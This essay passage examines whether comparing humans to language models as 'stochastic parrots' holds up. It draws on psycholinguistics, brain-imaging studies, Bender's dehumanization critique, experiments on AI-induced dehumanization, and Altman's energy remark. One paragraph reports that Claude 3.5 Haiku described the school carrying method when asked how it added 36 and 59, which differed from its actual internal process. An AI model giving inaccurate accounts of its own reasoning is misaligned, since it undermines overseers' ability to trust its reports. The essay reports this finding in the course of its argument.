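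Probability still matters once the speaker has a message. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a speaker who keeps the message fixed and chooses the words that will best help a particular listener understand it, with a penalty for wording that is rare or wrong for that listener. Someone who normally says "flat" might say "apartment" to a listener who sounds American. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) also assumes that speakers prefer less surprising wording, but it compares only alternatives that would serve the speaker's goal. In both accounts, prediction helps speakers choose wording that serves their purpose.

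In some versions of predictive coding, a speaker's purpose would also count as a prediction, which the speaker makes come true by acting. On that view, someone who wants the salt predicts having it and then asks for it. This keeps the theory simple, but it stretches "prediction" to include wanting, and a person who wants something is not a parrot in the critics' sense.

*A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* used a language model's representation of each word to estimate activity in the speaker's and listener's brains during conversation. The estimates were most accurate about 300 milliseconds before each word in the speaker and about 250 milliseconds after it in the listener. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) examined brain scans of seven Japanese speakers as they chatted about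 everyday subjects such as their families. Models fitted their brain activity during both speaking and listening, but in different patterns across the brain.

Neither result shows that people choose their words as a model does. In both studies, the researchers gave the model the words the speaker had said, and the model's representation of those words matched activity in the speaker's brain. That match is little evidence of why the speaker chose those words.

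Defenders of the comparison often point out that people are not always good judges of why they chose something. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People caught only about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected photograph had, such as earrings.

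Language models can also misdescribe how they reach an answer. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one process estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one.

This is probably the closest people come to fitting Altman's description. People can explain their own behavior with a plausible story that fits the occasion, and they can't always tell that they are doing it. But the people in the experiment had looked at two faces and preferred one, and they were trying to answer the experimenter's question. They were wrong about their reasons, but that doesn't mean they had none, or that they would be equally wrong about what was on the table in front of them.

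### A question about the rain

Suppose someone phones a friend and asks whether it is raining. The friend looks out of the window and says, "Yes, bring a coat." Both "yes" and "no" are likely words after that question, and the friend chooses between them based on the weather outside. The friend mentions a coat because they have worked out why the caller is asking. A language model trained only to predict the next token, with no information beyond the conversation, would continue with whatever its training text made probable, and would give the same probabilities on a dry day.

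A language model in 2026 can check a weather service. It writes a request, and a program sends it and adds the result to the model's input, which changes the probabilities of the words that follow. Whether the model answers "yes" now depends on the weather, as long as the service is right. Unlike the friend at the window, the model has never felt rain. But someone in a windowless office would check the same service, and nobody would say she was parroting because she hadn't looked outside.

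Further training changes what a model's probabilities represent. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe the usual steps. People rank a model's answers, and engineers train a second model to imitate those rankings, then adjust the first model to score well with the second. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. The model still writes one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect which answers earned a reward as well as what a human author would have written next.

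Kempt and Lavie think that "stochastic parrot" suited earlier models but should now be dropped, partly because newer models can write out intermediate steps, find mistakes in them and try again. They still believe that these models lack common sense and any grounding in the world. Access to a weather service gives a model a little of that grounding, at least for questions about the weather.

It is harder to say whether the model answers in order to inform the caller. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, argue that training a model to be helpful imposes a goal structure on it from outside, so it appears to have communicative intentions. They attribute any goals to a character the model simulates, and regard those goals as simulated too.

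Their own experiment tested something narrower. They had a model write poems about animals, then measured the probability it assigned to the same words when the prompt asked it to rate the poem instead of writing it. Switching from writing to rating changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as rewording the request to write did. So although a model reads and writes with the same mechanism, its role in the conversation affects the probabilities it assigns to words. The experiment doesn't show that a model has a goal when it writes, such as keeping the caller dry.

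The friend's intention shows in what the friend does next. If the caller mishears, the friend repeats the message, and if the rain stops before the caller leaves, the friend may call back. Engineers could build a system that did both. Critics could still object that the system got its goal from training, but on Alexander's account people got theirs from evolution, so an outside source can't be enough to make an intention unreal.

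## The charge that the comparison dehumanizes people

Bender's objection to Altman's tweet is moral as well as factual. In March 2023 she told Weil that people constantly reply to her that humans are just stochastic parrots. She thought they wanted so badly to believe that language models are intelligent that they were willing to take themselves as a point of reference and "devalue that to match what ...".

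She developed the objection in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’* (Bender, 2024). She writes that people often ask her, "How do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" She has decided not to talk with anyone who won't accept her humanity "as a basic axiom of the conversation". In February 2026, she gave the question its own slide in a lecture also called *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), just before her definition of dehumanization.

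The argument is older than the tweet. In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said the tweet was part of the reason for the 2024 paper. But Weil describes her giving a lecture with the same title as the paper in Toronto in the summer of 2022, months before Altman's tweet. Most of the paper is about other practices, such as software that claims to detect criminality from a photograph, and platforms that hire people to label data and show them to clients only as ID numbers.

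### What Bender means by dehumanization

Bender counts any of three things as dehumanization:

1. A state of mind, in which someone fails to perceive another person as fully human.
2. An act that expresses this state of mind, or that otherwise implies that another person is not fully human.
3. The experience of being the target of such acts, or of acts that deny someone's human experience or human rights.

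Bender uses "fully human" to mean being entitled to all human rights, having an inner life and a point of view as much as anyone else does, and being welcome as one's full self. She starts from the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's thin definition of dehumanization as depicting, regarding or treating people as not human or less human. Kronfeldner warns that scholars agree on little beyond that. Bender also draws on Alexander Weheliye, who describes race as a system that sorts people into full humans, not-quite-humans and nonhumans.

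The tweet would fall under the second part of the definition if it implies that Altman's readers are less than fully human, even if he didn't look down on anyone. Bender thinks it does imply this. In the interview she says "stochastic parrot" means a system with no inner life, which is a plain description of a language model but "a very insulting, dehumanising thing to say about people".

This reads more into the phrase than the 2021 paper's definition, which describes joining words without reference to meaning and does not mention inner life. Someone could believe that people talk this way and still believe that they feel pain. The tweet also differs from the sorting that Weheliye describes, because Altman applied the phrase to everyone, including himself, and so ranked nobody below anyone else. Bender's definition of dehumanization can still cover the tweet, since an insult to the whole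 species is an insult to each member. But because Altman begins with "i am", it is hard to see contempt for other people in the joke.

### Machines as people and people as machines

Bender places the comparison in a longer history of describing brains as computers. She relies on *The brain is a computer is a brain* (Baria and Cross, 2021), which points out that this metaphor runs in both directions. Neuroscientists call the brain a computer to explain the brain, and technology companies call the computer a brain to explain, or sell, the computer. Most metaphors don't reverse so easily. "Love is a journey" tells you something about love, but "a journey is love" means something else. With brains and computers, the two directions get mixed up, perhaps partly because "computer" originally meant a person who did calculations.

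Baria and Cross think that comparing the mind to a computer leads people to see too little complexity in the human mind and to credit the computer with "more wisdom than is due". They also connect the comparison to an old ranking of reason above emotion, which people have used to justify the rule of men over women and of one race over another. If people are valued for being rational, and computers seem purely rational, then people who seem more like computers will rank above those who seem less like them.

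Their evidence for the social effects is indirect. They cite experiments in which changing a metaphor, such as calling crime a "virus" instead of a "beast", shifted people's opinions on what to do about it. These experiments make it plausible that the brain metaphor also affects opinion, but they did not test that metaphor.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar complaint in 1985, in a passage that Bender quotes, as do Baria and Cross. He thought that talking about machines as if they were people led to talking about people "in mechanistic terminology". His example was writing about computer-assisted learning, which in his view reduced education to building up conditioned reflexes, as if Pavlov's dog were a good model of humanity. He added that this model captured only a minute fraction of what is involved in being a dog. Dijkstra was reporting an impression of what he had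 read, but he identified a real risk that a description suited to the machine leaves out most of what a teacher cares about.

Bender's most specific example is about disability. In a 2021 blog post, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, discussed Daniel Kish, who is blind, and Helen Keller, who was Deafblind. He argued that people can form concepts without any one sense, even concepts of things they can't perceive, and that language models might therefore be forming concepts too. Bender replies that because he could not show that models have inner lives and relationships, he ended up likening blind and Deafblind people, because of their disability, to something "patently not human". In the 2026 lecture she said the same argument had reappeared in the *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues.

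The logic of this parity argument doesn't demean Keller, because it works only if her understanding is beyond doubt. But the objection has force against the choice of example. The tweet compares everyone to a model, while the Keller argument picks out a small group whose members have often had to prove that they can think. It also leaves out how Keller learned language, from a teacher who spelled words into her hand while she touched the things they named. Agüera y Arcas could have made the same point with people's understanding of ultraviolet light, which nobody can see.

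### Whether the comparison is false, harmful or wishful

Bender charges that the comparison is false, that it harms people, and that people make it because they want to believe in the models. Any of these three charges could be right even if the others were wrong. Baria and Cross take no position on whether the brain is a computer, because they think a true statement can still do damage. Their example is "a gun is a hole-puncher", which is accurate if a hole-puncher is anything that puts holes in things, but would be a bad slogan for a public campaign.

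Each charge also needs its own evidence. To show that the comparison is false, Bender needs facts about how people produce language. To show that it is harmful, she needs evidence that people who hear it think less of others or treat them worse. The charge of wishful thinking is about the speakers, and it would be stronger if people made the comparison mainly when they stood to gain from it.

To show that the comparison is false, Bender can rely on her argument about form and meaning, and the evidence on how people choose what to say also favors her. But her refusal to discuss whether she is a parrot is not evidence against the comparison, and someone who is honestly in doubt has no reason to accept her answer as an axiom.

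Bender's refusal is still reasonable, because nothing more she said could settle a doubt about whether her sentences mean anything. Her axiom is close to Turing's "polite convention that everyone thinks", except that she applies it only to people. Accepting the axiom doesn't rule out the parity argument, which assumes that people understand what they say. A defender of models can fully accept Bender's humanity and still ask whether she would also fail her own test.

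A mechanical account of thought need not lower anyone's rights, and Bender's own view of rights supports this. After the Toronto lecture, a man in the audience suggested that if people deserve moral respect, it may not be because of their species. According to Weil, Bender replied that everyone is owed a certain respect "by virtue of being human". If that is right, people are owed respect however their brains put sentences together, even if they do it by prediction. The men with severe aphasia whom Varley and colleagues studied could hardly use sentences, and they had the same rights as anyone else.

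In the interview, Bender accuses Altman of minimizing what it is to be human "with the goal of lifting up these systems". Altman runs a company that sells a language model, so it makes sense to check his claims about these models carefully, but a wishful or self-serving motive doesn't make a claim false. The motive also doesn't fit everyone who plays down human abilities. Yann LeCun denies that humans are general reasoners, but he is also a prominent skeptic about language models.

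Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* that the psychologist Benoît Monin noticed people dismissing each advance in AI as "just mimicry and pattern matching". Monin and his colleague Erik Santoro wondered whether people were defending their sense of being special. Such a motive might explain why someone calls a model a parrot, but it wouldn't show that the description is wrong.

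Bender's best rejoinder is about harm. A neuroscientist can say that the brain learns by prediction and still believe that people mean what they say, but someone who calls people stochastic parrots, in the sense of the 2021 paper, denies that they do. Many rights are useless unless others take a person's words as meant. A patient who says the pain is getting worse needs the doctor to take this as a report of pain, and a worker who complains about a supervisor needs someone to treat it as a complaint. A listener who thought these were only likely strings of words would have nothing to respond to, whatever rights the speaker had on paper.

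This shows that the belief would be dangerous if anyone held it and acted on it. Altman gave no sign of doing so, and he evidently expected his readers to get the joke. Experiments would be needed to find out whether such remarks make listeners take other people less seriously.

### Experiments on how people are valued

Santoro and Monin's experiments seem at first to show the opposite of what Bender fears. According to Simmons, they listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI shares, such as using logic, remembering things and using language, and ten that are distinctive of humans, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that respondents saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the distinctive attributes.

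In the main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, and then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher, which Santoro and Monin called the "AI effect". They had also expected people to rate the shared attributes, such as language, lower, but people did not. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 people, all conducted before ChatGPT made language models widely known.

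In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) found that describing AI as empathetic can lead people to see other people as less human. In one experiment, 280 people read an article about AI that ended by saying either that AI can understand emotions and respond with empathy, or that it still does this badly. They then rated AI and a typical person on a scale from 0, a mindless object, to 100, a fully mature human. Those who read about empathetic AI gave AI a higher average rating than the other group did (41 versus 27) and a typical person a lower one (78 versus 83).

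Reading about empathetic AI also seemed to affect what people did. After reading about harsh working conditions at Amazon's warehouses, participants chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card for a chance to win it. Of those who had read about empathetic AI, 65 percent chose Amazon, compared with 52 percent of the others. In another experiment, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service and could then donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for human staff. Of those told that the assistant responded to customers' emotions, 37 percent donated, compared with 50 percent of the others.

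Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation. When an AI seems to have a mind, people put it closer to the human category. They still think it has less of a mind than a person, so their idea of a person moves down toward it. Herak, Kervyn and Thomson found something similar in advertising in *Pairing People with Products*. When a person and an object were shown together with attention on the object, people rated the object higher than when it appeared alone, and rated the person lower. This is roughly the two-way effect that Baria and Cross describe.

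The effect has limits that matter for the tweet. Kim and McGill had 651 people read about a therapy program that responded to emotions, a medical diagnosis program or a simple survey tool. On a seven-point scale, dehumanization averaged 3.12 in the therapy group, 2.92 in the diagnosis group and 2.86 in the survey group. The last two did not differ reliably, so intelligence without apparent feeling had no clear effect.

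In an experiment with 451 people, the result reversed when a robot was described as having inhuman abilities. Participants watched the robot either dance, which made it seem to have more of a mind, or run an obstacle course. Among those who read that it had roughly human abilities, the dancing robot led to more dehumanization of people than the obstacle-course robot did, 3.32 against 2.99. It led to less, 2.83 against 3.16, among those who read that it could also see infrared and X-rays. Kim and McGill think these powers reminded people of the boundary between humans and machines. A current chatbot can sound sympathetic and also answer faster than any person, so it is hard to say which description fits it better.

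The effects are small, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, and Kim and McGill measured them within minutes. Everyone in their experiments read about or watched some kind of AI, so the results compare one kind of AI with another and can't show whether AI in general makes people think less of each other.

The two lines of research also conflict less than they appear to. Santoro and Monin asked which traits make someone human, while Kim and McGill mostly asked how human people seem. After reading about AI, someone could decide that feelings matter most to being human and also see a little less feeling in a stranger on the phone.

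These experiments changed only how the machine was described. None told participants that people are like language models, which is the comparison Altman made. The closest evidence on how listeners would take his comparison comes from *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a survey of 975 people, who rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Most people would therefore probably take being compared to ChatGPT as a demotion. A direct test would have some people read that humans are stochastic parrots and others read the same facts about models without the comparison, and then measure how each group treated another person.

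### Altman on the energy it takes to "train a human"

Altman made a related comparison in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the week of the India AI Impact Summit. When an interviewer asked about the electricity that AI uses, he answered, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," and some of the audience laughed. He counted 20 years of life and food as part of that energy, and then the evolution of the 100 billion people who had ever lived, according to *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* in *Fortune* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

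Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Gizmodo described a colder reception online than at the event.

Altman's argument was narrower than the line people quoted. He thought it unfair to count the energy for training a model but not the energy for raising a person, and proposed comparing only what each uses to answer a question once trained. He said AI had probably already caught up by that measure. In June 2025, he said a ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses that much in about a minute, and many questions take a person longer. The claim is not absurd, although his figure is older than GPT-5 and the energy varies with the task.

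It is also a poor answer to a question about electricity. Children need food whether or not anyone builds data centers, so asking a model instead of a person saves none of the energy used to raise that person. Counting that energy as part of training makes sense only if people grow up in order to answer questions. The remark is compatible with people having rights and inner lives, so it fits Bender's definition of dehumanization less well than the tweet does. It fits Dijkstra's complaint better, because it describes childhood in terms suited to a machine and leaves out nearly everything childhood is for.
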